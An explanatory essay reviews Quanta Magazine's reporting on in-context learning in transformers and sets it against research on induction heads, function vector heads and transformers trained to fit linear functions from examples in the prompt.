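# Quanta Magazine's reporting on how transformers learn from prompts

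## What in-context learning is and what Quanta has published on it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a new task from examples or other text in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. For example, a large model given the lines "Lisbon: Portugal" and "Nairobi: Kenya", then a third line that stops at "Lima:", will continue with "Peru" without being told that the task is to name countries. The ability drew wide attention in 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, and researchers still disagree about what happens inside a model when it works. Quanta Magazine, a science magazine supported by the Simons Foundation, explained part of the answer to general readers in April 2022. It has published a good deal on language models since then. Some of it is close to this subject, and one sentence appears to conflict with the 2022 article.

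### How a language model works

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it gives a probability to every "token", which may be a word or a piece of one.) A chatbot writes its replies by repeatedly picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text.

The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions or even trillions of them, and nobody knows how to choose good values in advance. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, developers start with random values and have the model predict the next word in snippets from an enormous body of text, trillions of times. After each attempt, a separate algorithm nudges the parameters to make the correct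 word slightly more probable.

That algorithm is a form of gradient descent. Write $\theta$ for the whole list of parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the model's error, usually the average of $-\log p_\theta(\text{actual next word} \mid \text{text before it})$, which is large when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. The gradient $\nabla L$ records, for each parameter, how fast the error would rise if that parameter went up a little. One step of training moves every parameter the other way:

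$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice developers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of text each time, hence the name "stochastic gradient descent". Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, holds in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of this algorithm. The main training phase, pretraining, is over before any user types a prompt. Developers usually add further training to suit the model to its job, and that changes the parameters too.

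Large language models are built on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its distinctive component is the attention head, which moves information from some positions in the text to others. In the sentence "Marta put the letter in the drawer and locked it", a head at the word "it" computes a score for each earlier word and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then adds information from those words, in proportion to their weights, to the model's representation of "it". If "drawer" gets most of the weight, information about the drawer is now available at "it". In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyse attention heads as movers of information. Models stack many layers of these heads. GPT-3 has 96 layers, in which attention alternates with blocks of ordinary artificial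 neurons.

A running model contains two kinds of numbers. The parameters determine how a head scores words, and they stay fixed as the model runs. Researchers call the scores, and everything the model computes from them, activations, and these are different for every text.

### The puzzle

The prompt, or context, is the text a trained model receives before it produces an output. Unlike training, prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so one might expect a prompt to draw on what the model learned in training without adding new skills.

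In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, without changing those parameters. The "zero-shot" prompt held only an instruction and the question, the "one-shot" prompt added a worked example, and the "few-shot" prompt included as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Larger models tended to gain more from examples.

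Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) says that learning from the context "should not be possible", because the parameters change only in training. That is a little too strong, since a fixed procedure can learn from data. For example, a spreadsheet formula can fit a trend line to whatever figures you paste in and predict the next value. The formula never changes, but its prediction depends entirely on the figures. GPT-3 is odd because nobody wrote such a procedure for it. Its developers trained it to predict the next word, and something that behaves like a learning procedure formed inside it. This raises the question of what that something is.

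Brown and colleagues also raised the possibility that the examples don't teach the model anything, and only indicate which of the tasks it learned in pretraining the user wants. That could be true of the Lima example, since lists of countries and their capitals are all over the internet. A rise in the TriviaQA score doesn't settle the question either, because a few examples could help just by showing what form an answer should take.

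To get further, researchers needed tasks for which they controlled what the model had seen before. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) took this approach, using simple mathematical functions. It also uses the term "in-context learning" more narrowly than Quanta did. The prompt consists of input-output pairs from some task, followed by a new input, and the model has to supply the output. Quanta's 2022 wording, that a model apparently learns "novel abilities from the context", would also cover a prompt without such pairs.

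### Quanta's coverage from 2022 to 2024

Quanta's article of April 14, 2022 remains its main account of in-context learning. It names the phenomenon, explains why it is puzzling, and reports a mechanism for part of it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had found "induction heads," which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Quanta's later pieces address the subject indirectly.

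Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (March 16, 2023) covers "emergent" abilities, which large models have and smaller ones lack. Its main evidence comes from BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks that researchers assembled to find the limits of language models. On about 5% of the tasks, performance jumped once models passed some threshold size. For instance, models with a few million parameters couldn't do three-digit addition, but accuracy rose sharply in some models with tens of billions.

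The 2023 article's link to prompts is the phrase "few-shot learning", which Quanta explained as a model's ability to solve problems it has never, or rarely, seen before. But Brown and colleagues used "shots" to mean the examples in the prompt, so a zero-shot prompt has none, however many similar problems the model was trained on. Quanta's definition leaves out these examples, so a reader who relied on it would miss what makes few-shot learning puzzling.

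Elsewhere in the same article, though, Quanta Magazine described several cases in which the prompt made a large difference. In one BIG-bench task, models had to name a film from a row of emojis. When researchers made the task multiple choice, performance improved more gradually with model size instead of jumping suddenly. Google researchers found that a model could solve a math word problem when prompted to explain its reasoning, but not otherwise. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic reported that a model's answers became less biased when researchers added an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. These cases don't involve learning from examples in Garg and colleagues' sense, but they show how much a model's measured ability can depend on text it receives after training.

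Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, offered the magazine two possible explanations for why abilities emerge in larger models. The models may really acquire something fundamentally new. The less exciting possibility is that what looks new is the culmination of a statistical process inside the model, with large models learning heuristics that are out of reach for those with fewer parameters or poorer data. Pavlick said that nobody could tell which explanation was right because too little was known about how the models work "under the hood". She was talking about size rather than prompts, but much the same question arises when a model picks up a task from examples, and answering it also requires looking inside the model.

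Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (February 2024) reports a challenge to the magazine's 2023 story on emergence. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argue that sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the models. BIG-bench had marked addition as right or wrong, and by that standard GPT-3 abruptly learned to add at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. Under this scoring, answering 100 plus 278 with 376 earns zero, the same as answering −9.34, even though 376 is much closer. When the Stanford group gave partial credit for each correct digit, scores improved gradually with model size.

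When a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, a model's score can seem to take off even though its skill is improving steadily. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^3$. As $p$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.03 to 0.22 to 0.73.

Not everyone agreed that this rules out emergence. Jason Wei, a computer scientist at OpenAI who had compiled a list of emergent abilities, replied that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that jumps remain in the literature even for one-step predictions and continuous measures. The article doesn't discuss prompts, and knowing how suddenly an ability appears as models grow tells us little about how a model uses an example once it has the ability. The dispute is still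 relevant to in-context learning because Brown and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from examples also depends on a choice of scores, and the gain might look different under others.

### The 2025 glossary, and what "integrate" has to mean

On April 30, 2025, Quanta published several pieces on AI, including *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean*, a glossary of 19 terms. It has no entry for "in-context learning" or "prompt". Under "inference", the term for what happens when a trained network computes a prediction, Quanta writes that "current models can only integrate new information during training, not during inference".

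Taken at face value, that contradicts Quanta Magazine's 2022 article, which reported that once a model's prompt contained enough different worked examples, it could correctly answer arithmetic questions it had never seen. Those examples are new information that the model receives during inference.

Both statements can be true only if "integrate" means a lasting change. The glossary's own example supports that reading, since the entry goes on to explain why models have "knowledge cutoffs", such as October 2024 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model's parameters contain nothing about a news report from December 2024. The model can answer questions about the report if it is pasted into the prompt, but not in a new conversation without it. The glossary's sentence is right about what a model retains but wrong about what it can use while it runs, so "retain" would have been a safer verb.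 The later entry on "reasoning" describes models that generate prompts for themselves at inference time and sometimes give more accurate answers as a result, which could hardly happen if text added after training made no difference.

Pavlick drew roughly this distinction a few weeks later in *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?*, an episode of Quanta Magazine's podcast. The host, Janna Levin, asked whether models keep learning after training or stay frozen until the next round. Pavlick answered that it depends on what you mean by learning. Developers can update the weights (another word for parameters). They can also leave the main model alone and store information about a user in a side file, which is how a chatbot can bring up the details of a daughter's birthday party the next day. Pavlick called both of these learning and suggested telling them apart by how easy they are to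 undo. Deleting the side file restores the original model, but after an update to the weights, nobody would know which ones to reset.

That conversation didn't cover examples in a prompt. By Pavlick's test, they would fall at the far end of the scale, because the model loses whatever it got from the prompt once the prompt is gone, so there is nothing to undo.

### Other pieces from 2025 and 2026

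The April 2025 package also included an oral history of language research, for which Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers. Several recalled encountering in-context learning, though they didn't call it that. Nazneen Rajani found it "mind-boggling" that you could teach GPT-3 a completely new task in three or four lines of ordinary language. Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to embarrass the model with logic questions, expecting to show that it had only memorized things, but after several tries had to admit to colleagues that it was "much more than a party trick". Tal Linzen of New York University said that getting a model to do something just by typing an instruction would have seemed unthinkable five or ten years earlier. These are first impressions, though Potts's comes closest to a test. They show how much the behavior surprised people who knew the field,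 but they don't establish whether GPT-3 was learning tasks or recognizing them.

The 2025 pieces contain very little about mechanism. In its explainer on why language models are hard to understand, Quanta Magazine mentioned that researchers had identified procedures models use to retrieve relevant words from earlier in a sentence, the subject of the 2022 article. It also warned that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary. If so, a mechanism that explains one case of learning from a prompt may not explain another.

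Quanta's most recent relevant passage is in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 31, 2026), an essay about models that write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. A 2024 Quanta article discussed why such intermediate text helps. The technique began in 2022 as a way of prompting. Users put examples of written-out reasoning in the prompt, or just asked the models to think step by step, and the models did better on simple logic and math problems. Developers later trained models to produce such text on their own, which the models then use as further context.

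Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University argues that the extra text a model generates fills the context and makes a suitable answer more probable. He calls the process "approximate retrieval" from the training data and places it between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. His laboratory replaced a model's correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, that the model reasons as a human would. Kambhampati's hypothesis concerns text that a model generates, and it may not hold for examples that a user supplies. Still, it is the closest Quanta's recent pieces come to a theory of how context changes the behavior of a model with fixed parameters, and it is closer to the deflationary reading that Brown and colleagues had left open.

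Searches by author and by topic found no Quanta article on the experiments of Garg and colleagues, or on the two best-known accounts of what a model does with its examples, which liken it to gradient descent and to Bayesian inference. Quanta's *Interpretability* page, which goes back to January 2019, lists the April 2022 article but nothing on Garg and colleagues. On its *Large language models* page, none of the nine latest pieces, from December 2025 to November 2026, has a headline or summary about learning from prompts. Such an article could still exist, and a piece can discuss the subject without mentioning it in the headline, as the July 2026 essay does. Elsewhere, MIT News and Vice both covered related work in February 2023.

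## Induction heads: the explanation Quanta gave in 2022

Quanta Magazine's April 2022 article covers two papers from Anthropic. In the first, from December 2021, Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers with no neuron layers and at most two layers of attention heads. Less than three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that a mechanism found in those small models also matters in much larger ones.

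### From "Smith" to "Gigamuru"

Quanta began with the bigram model, which learns from its training text what word most often follows each word. It writes "grass" after "green", whatever came earlier. A transformer without attention layers can do no better, because it cannot move information between positions.

One layer of attention heads lets the model use an earlier word as well. Quanta's example is the prompt "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor", which should continue with "Smith". A head has learned in training to look for a common name after "Doctor", and it finds "Smith" earlier in the sentence. It then looks up what it has learned to associate with "Smith", which is "Smith" again, and makes that word more probable. The head ends up copying "Smith", but both steps depend on associations stored in the parameters.

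Elhage and colleagues call such an association a "skip-trigram". By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree. A head stores where to look separately from what to output, so one that makes "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" more likely must also make "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely.

Now change Smith's name to "Gigamuru", which Quanta made up. The one-layer model has no associations for this name, so it can't produce it. (This simplifies a little. A real model would split the name into familiar tokens, but it would still have learned nothing about that particular sequence of them.)

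A second layer solves the problem. In the first layer, a head looks one word back from every position and records what it finds, so the position of "Gigamuru" now also holds the information that "Doctor" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Doctor" searches for a position with that record, finds "Gigamuru" and copies it. Write $x_j$ for the word at position $j$, and let $i$ be the current position. The induction head gives an earlier position $j$ a high score when

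$$x_{j-1} = x_i$$

and then raises the probability of $x_j$. In the Gigamuru sentence $i = 8$ and $j = 2$, since words 1 and 8 are both "Doctor". Olsson and colleagues write the rule as [A][B] ... [A] → [B]. It holds for any A and B, which is why an unfamiliar name is no obstacle.

This takes two layers because a head scores an earlier word using only what is stored at that word's position and at the current one. The word before that earlier word affects the score only if another head has already copied it across. To test their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues gave it a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Statistics about which token usually follows another don't help with random tokens, but the induction heads still found the right places to copy from.

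Quanta then applied the idea to arithmetic. The prompt contains the question "What is 48 plus 76?", the answer 124, and the same question again. A full-scale model answers correctly, and an induction head could produce that answer by copying 124 from the prompt, without doing any addition. Quanta concluded that induction heads resolve "at least part of the puzzle" of how models learn with fixed parameters, namely the simple, repetitious forms of that learning. This conclusion is well supported, but the article's claims about large models and less repetitive tasks need more evidence.

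### What Anthropic measured

Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at many points during training. They defined an induction head by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must make that token more probable.

In models with more than one layer, these heads formed abruptly early in training, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models' in-context learning, as the researchers measured it, rose from less than 0.15 to roughly 0.4 nats and then stayed there. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gain of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability, on a geometric average. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing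 "The Dursleys", which had occurred before, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both previous times.

The researchers point out that two things that happen together may have a common cause. Perhaps models learn at this moment to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are only one of the results. So the team also altered the architecture to let a head take the previous token into account without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which normally never go through the change, then did, and two-layer models went through it sooner.

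Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models without neuron layers, almost all of the measured in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. This is their best evidence, but they did not run this test on the full-scale models. They explain in a footnote that the computation needed to remove every head in turn grows faster than the model does.

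Anthropic's researchers rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with neuron layers, and medium and correlational for large models. Quanta reported that the findings "carry over" to full-scale transformers. It hedged by writing that induction heads "appear to" contribute strongly, but didn't mention that Anthropic had removed heads only from the small models.

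### Two meanings of in-context learning

The number that jumped to 0.4 doesn't measure what most readers of the article would have had in mind. Olsson and colleagues took the model's average error at the 50th token of a text and compared it with the error at the 500th:

$$\text{in-context learning} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_t$ is the average error at position $t$, calculated as in training. (They subtract in the opposite order in their formal definition, which only flips the sign.) Quanta meant picking up new abilities from the prompt, and its worked examples of arithmetic are close to the few-shot learning that Brown and colleagues reported for GPT-3.

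The paper distinguishes the two meanings and chooses falling error because it doesn't depend on anyone's selection of tasks. A drawback is that this measure counts anything in the earlier text that helps, including names and stock phrases. A model could do well on a novel just by learning to repeat a character's name, such as "Dursley".

One of the paper's own results is a reason to doubt that the measures are interchangeable. The score was about 0.4 nats for nearly every model past the abrupt change, from a tiny two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters. In few-shot learning, by contrast, Brown and colleagues found that larger models tend to gain more from examples. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models get most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and that a further gain of 0.4 nats is harder for them because their error is already lower. That may be right,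 but a score that barely differs between tiny and large models is weak evidence about few-shot learning, the ability that made GPT-3 surprising.

### The translation claim

Quanta also wrote that the researchers had shown that induction heads are "involved" in less repetitive kinds of in-context learning, and gave "learning to translate" as an example. The support comes from examples of individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. Olsson and colleagues showed one of them processing an English sentence followed by its French and German translations. As the model read the translations, the head attended to the earlier word whose meaning came next, so its attention moved out of sequence where the word order differed.

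The same head passed the random-token test, scoring 0.85 for attending to the right token but only 0.20 for copying it. Its direct effect on the output favored the correct translation overall but not at every word, and the researchers guessed that later layers process its output further.

They proposed that such heads follow a looser version of the rule, [A\*][B\*] ... [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. Another head seemed to do this with made-up categories. Each line of the prompt paired a month or a color with an animal or a fruit and ended with a number for the type of pair, so "June lion" got 0 and "blue cherry" got 3. When the model had to supply the number, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct type.

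These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, and "plausibility" is the paper's rating for them. They don't show that the model would translate worse without the head. "Learning to translate" is also too strong, since the model could have learned French and German in pretraining. Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, was more careful in Quanta's article: "It's not purporting to explain the entire mechanism." He added that the heads only "seem to be involved".

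In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ran the missing test on four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a list of ten words and had it produce a second list, such as their English translations. They disabled selected heads by replacing their output with an average, so that it no longer depended on the prompt. Without the heads that copy single tokens, Llama-2-7b could no longer repeat nonsense, but it could still translate. Translation got worse when they disabled a largely separate group, the "concept induction heads," which carry the meaning of a whole word.

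In another experiment, they took the output of these heads from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted it into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child".

So Quanta's word "involved" is accurate if concept induction heads count as induction heads, but less so under Anthropic's definition, which depends on copying random tokens. The division between the two kinds of head isn't absolute, though. Some heads seem to do both jobs, the results for one of the four models were less clear, and token-copying heads may help with translation when each word is a single token.

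### Removing heads from larger models

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied few-shot learning in general. They compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers and checked whether the correct answer became more probable.

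They then disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Disabling induction heads did more damage than disabling random ones. But heads that score highly as one type also tend to score fairly highly as the other, so the researchers repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function vector heads active. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads now did about as little damage as disabling random ones. When the researchers instead kept the top induction heads active, disabling function vector heads still hurt accuracy badly.

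This procedure can't determine which property makes a head useful when it has both. But it shows that heads good only at induction contribute little to few-shot accuracy in the larger models, while in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

Yin and Steinhardt also used Anthropic's measure, the difference in error between the 50th and 500th tokens, and got the opposite ranking. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Olsson and colleagues could therefore be right about the role of induction heads in reducing error, even if Quanta's readers came away with the wrong idea about how models learn from examples.

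An earlier study, Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), supports the opposite view. The researchers had Llama-3-8B label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "Q A Q A", and "Bar" if they were random. With ten examples, the model was right 91.3% of the time. When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores, about ten heads, accuracy fell to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Disabling a random 1% of heads left it at 85.9%. Blocking only the heads' attention to what had followed similar tokens had nearly the same effect as disabling them, so the induction pattern itself seems to matter.

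The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Crosbie and Shutova didn't separate induction heads from function vector heads, so some of the ten heads may have been both. Their task also suits copying, because the correct label is always somewhere in the examples, and a head can do most of the task by finding a similar example and copying its label.

### Answers that appear nowhere in the prompt

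Copying isn't enough when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, call such tasks "abstractive". An example is "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", where the model has to supply "Cairo". To test whether this ability develops from copying, they trained two one-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one normally and, for the other, ignored errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted (31.7% of the text), so that training did much less to encourage copying.

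The second model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random tokens. But on 34 abstractive tasks, it scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%, when none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question being asked. When examples could have the same answer, the ordinary model scored slightly higher, 20.6% to 19.5%. Evidently, part of the ordinary model's usual success came from copying the answer from an example.

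Both models are weak, and the main comparison rests on one training run for each. The second model also kept some ability to copy, so the experiment doesn't prove that a model needs no induction heads. But it is evidence against the idea that the sudden formation of these heads is a necessary step. Yin and Steinhardt had speculated that induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads, because many function vector heads start as induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues, however, found that function vector heads still developed in the model with weakened copying.

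Copying also fails on unseen arithmetic questions, which a model can answer after enough different examples, according to Quanta's article. Suppose a prompt gives the answers to 48 plus 76 and 31 plus 12, and then asks for 25 plus 62. A head that looks for what followed "A:" earlier will find 124 and 43, but the correct answer, 87, isn't in the prompt.

Function vector heads might supply the information that the task is addition, and the model may have learned to add in pretraining. That explanation works only for tasks the model has already learned. If the examples follow a rule made up for that prompt, the model may have no stored task to select and would have to infer the rule from the examples.

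## Learning a linear function from examples in the prompt

In August 2022, Garg and colleagues tested whether a transformer can infer a rule it hasn't stored. They trained small transformers from scratch on only numerical examples, because leaving out language gave them control over the training data. In language tasks, it's also often unclear what the best possible answer would be given only a few examples, so for their main experiment they chose a kind of function for which statisticians already know the best method.

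### A rule with a known answer

A linear function multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds the results. With two inputs it is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 1) → 2 and (1, −1) → 4, then asks for the output at (2, 1). The first example means that $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ and the second that $w_1 - w_2 = 4$. Adding the equations gives $2w_1 = 6$, so the weights are 3 and −1, and the answer is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. The number 5 doesn't appear in the prompt, so an induction head couldn't copy it from there.

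Without the second example, the weights (3, −1) still fit, but so do (2, 0), (0, 2) and infinitely many others. The usual choice is the pair with the smallest sum of squares, here (1, 1), which predicts 3. If the weights come from a bell curve centered on zero, as they did in this study, this choice is also the best. The remaining example fixes the sum of the weights at 2 but does not constrain their difference, so the best guess for the difference is its average, zero.

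Least squares applies the same reasoning to any number of inputs and examples. It chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(y_i - w \cdot x_i\right)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the list of inputs in example $i$, $y_i$ is the output, and $w \cdot x_i$ is the sum of each input times its weight. If several sets of weights tie, it takes the smallest. No method has a lower average error on this task, so the researchers knew exactly how well a perfect learner would do.

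### Training and results

In the main experiment each input was a list of 20 numbers, so each function had 20 weights. For every training prompt, the researchers drew new weights and new inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The transformer had to predict each output from the pairs before it, and training reduced the average squared error over all positions in the prompt:

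$$\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\left(M_\theta(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_i, y_i, x_{i+1}) - y_{i+1}\right)^2$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the model's prediction. The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. It trained for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, so training covered 32 million different functions. The first prompts were easier, with only 5 of the 20 inputs allowed to differ from zero, and later prompts gradually became longer and harder. This mostly saved time. Without the easy start, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply, and with 50 inputs it barely changed in 500,000 steps.

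The researchers then froze the parameters and tested the model on new functions. They divided the squared error by 20, so that always answering zero would score 1. With 20 examples, least squares has an error of 0, since 20 equations determine 20 weights. The transformer's error was 0.02, and with 40 examples it fell to 0.0006. With $k$ examples, where $k$ is less than 20, least squares has an expected error of $1 - k/20$, or 0.5 with ten, and the transformer's error was close to that. Simpler methods, such as averaging the outputs of the three most similar inputs, did far worse.

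Garg and colleagues checked whether the model could have looked up a similar function from its training. They calculated that even the best match among all 32 million training functions would leave an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct functions, where the best match would leave an error of about 0.5, and it still did nearly as well as the original. The models were therefore using the examples to work out weights, or something equivalent, that had not appeared in their training.

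They also trained separate transformers on three more complicated kinds of function, again with 20 inputs:

| Kind of function | Examples in prompt | Transformer's error | Error of standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with only 3 nonzero weights | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision tree with 4 levels of yes/no questions | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost), 0.80 (greedy tree learning) |
| Neural network with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training such a network on the examples) |

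Lasso is a variant of least squares that favors weights of zero. Ordinary least squares doesn't take advantage of the zeros, and its expected error with ten examples would still be 0.5. So the transformer had adapted to the kind of function it trained on, not just learned a general method for fitting lines.

The decision-tree comparison, which looks the most impressive, is a little unfair to XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees. Every question in these trees was whether some input was positive. The transformer could learn that from millions of training prompts, whereas XGBoost had to learn it from 100 examples. When the researchers gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, its error fell to 0.31, which is still well above the transformer's.

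### Outside the training range

A model that had learned least squares would also work on prompts unlike those in its training, so Garg and colleagues tried several. In one test, each of the 20 inputs kept the same sign throughout the examples, but the query's signs were random, so the query was usually in a region the examples didn't cover. The error with 40 examples rose only to 0.004. In another test, they added noise, which the model had never encountered, to the outputs. The model's error then showed a bump at around 20 examples, as the error of least squares does, because least squares fits the noise exactly when there are as many noisy examples as weights.

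Changes of scale increased the transformer's error more. With 40 examples, the error was 0.028 when the researchers tripled the weights and 0.58, about 20 times as large, when they tripled the inputs. Tripling either one has the same effect on the outputs, and least squares would have an error of 0 both times. Garg and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned to fit linear functions "to some generality", which seems about right.

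Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, judge transformers much less favorably. They trained more than 30 transformers on functions with a single input, $f(x) = ax + b$, where two examples are enough to find $a$ and $b$. They drew $a$, $b$ and $x$ from the standard normal distribution in training, then tested on larger values of $a$ and $b$. One model had the same number of layers and heads as Garg's. At three times the training scale, its average squared error was 0.3, compared with 19.2 for always answering zero. At ten times the scale, its error was 73.5, compared with 199.3 for answering zero. Averaging the three nearest examples, a crude method that Garg's model had easily beaten on functions with 20 inputs, gave an error of 4.0.

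When Naim and colleagues kept $a$, $b$ and $x$ between −5 and 5 in training, the largest possible training output was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. Given examples of $f(x) = 9x$, their largest model made predictions that followed the line up to about 30 and then levelled off. At $x = 4$, where the correct answer is 36, it would still predict roughly 30. Training on a wider range of numbers raised this limit but made the models less accurate on small numbers.

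These results don't contradict Garg's, because Garg's tests stopped at three times the training scale. To compare the two studies, we can divide each model's error by the error of always answering zero. With tripled weights, this ratio is about 0.3% for Garg's model (going by the paper's error formula, which doesn't adjust for scale) and under 2% for Naim's, so neither model collapses at that scale. For Naim's model, the ratio rises to about 6% at five times the training scale and 37% at ten times.

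The ceiling probably explains much of this. For Naim's 12-layer model it was about 13.7 in either direction. At three times the training scale, the outputs have a standard deviation of about 4, so nearly all of them fall within the ceiling. At ten times the scale, the standard deviation is about 14, and many outputs exceed it. In Garg's experiment, tripled weights give outputs with a standard deviation of about 13, but training had included more than a billion outputs, some of them beyond 27. Most of the "shifted" answers were therefore of a size that had occurred at least occasionally in training. The ceiling can't be the full explanation, though, because tripled inputs produce the same outputs and harmed performance much more.

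The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as learning a function. Garg and colleagues asked for low average error on functions drawn from a stated distribution, and their model achieved that. Naim and colleagues wanted a model to find $a$ and $b$ and apply them to any number, and none of their models did.

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested whether the models compute the right answer internally but fail to output it. Standard transformers rescale their internal numbers just before the output, and the researchers proved that this step imposes a fixed limit on the size of a prediction. They then trained a model without the step. It was just as accurate as the standard model at the training scale, with an error of about 0.000004. At ten times that scale, its error was 36, compared with 27 for the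 standard model, so removing the limit had not uncovered a correct calculation. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, likewise found that transformers trained on linear functions showed a failure to generalize that least squares can't account for.

The failure may depend on how varied the training functions are. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that transformers trained on functions with little variety learned a solution that worked only for similar functions. Transformers trained with variety above a certain threshold learned one that worked across the whole space of functions in the experiment. It is therefore risky to generalize from a single trained model's success or failure.

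### From small transformers to language models

Garg's experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a transformer that learns unfamiliar linear functions from its prompt. But this model trained on that exact task 32 million times, whereas language models train on text. Garg and colleagues say it is still an open question how far large language models learn from examples this way.

The closest evidence comes from *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), which tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two smaller models on nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of zeros. The tasks used as little natural language as possible, to make it harder for the models to rely on what they already knew. Each prompt held up to 100 examples, and the study collected 1.89 million predictions per model.

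The examples did help the models. Average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 of them, many more than the handful people usually supply. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but came close to normal once the prompt had enough examples. On one maze task, with no instructions at all, average accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. Part of that increase came from the models learning how to format their answers. The question had only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and the 9% mostly reflects answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors.

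How much the models learned varied a lot between tasks that look similar. With the best type of prompt, the four models averaged 94% at spotting a fixed pattern in a string, where the maximum was 95% because de Wynter had deliberately mislabeled 5% of the data. They averaged only 61% at judging whether one string was another in reverse. The task most like Garg's, and the only one that required a number as the answer, was to work out the final balance of a vending machine after a series of payments and purchases. Average accuracy on that task peaked at 16% and hardly changed with more examples.

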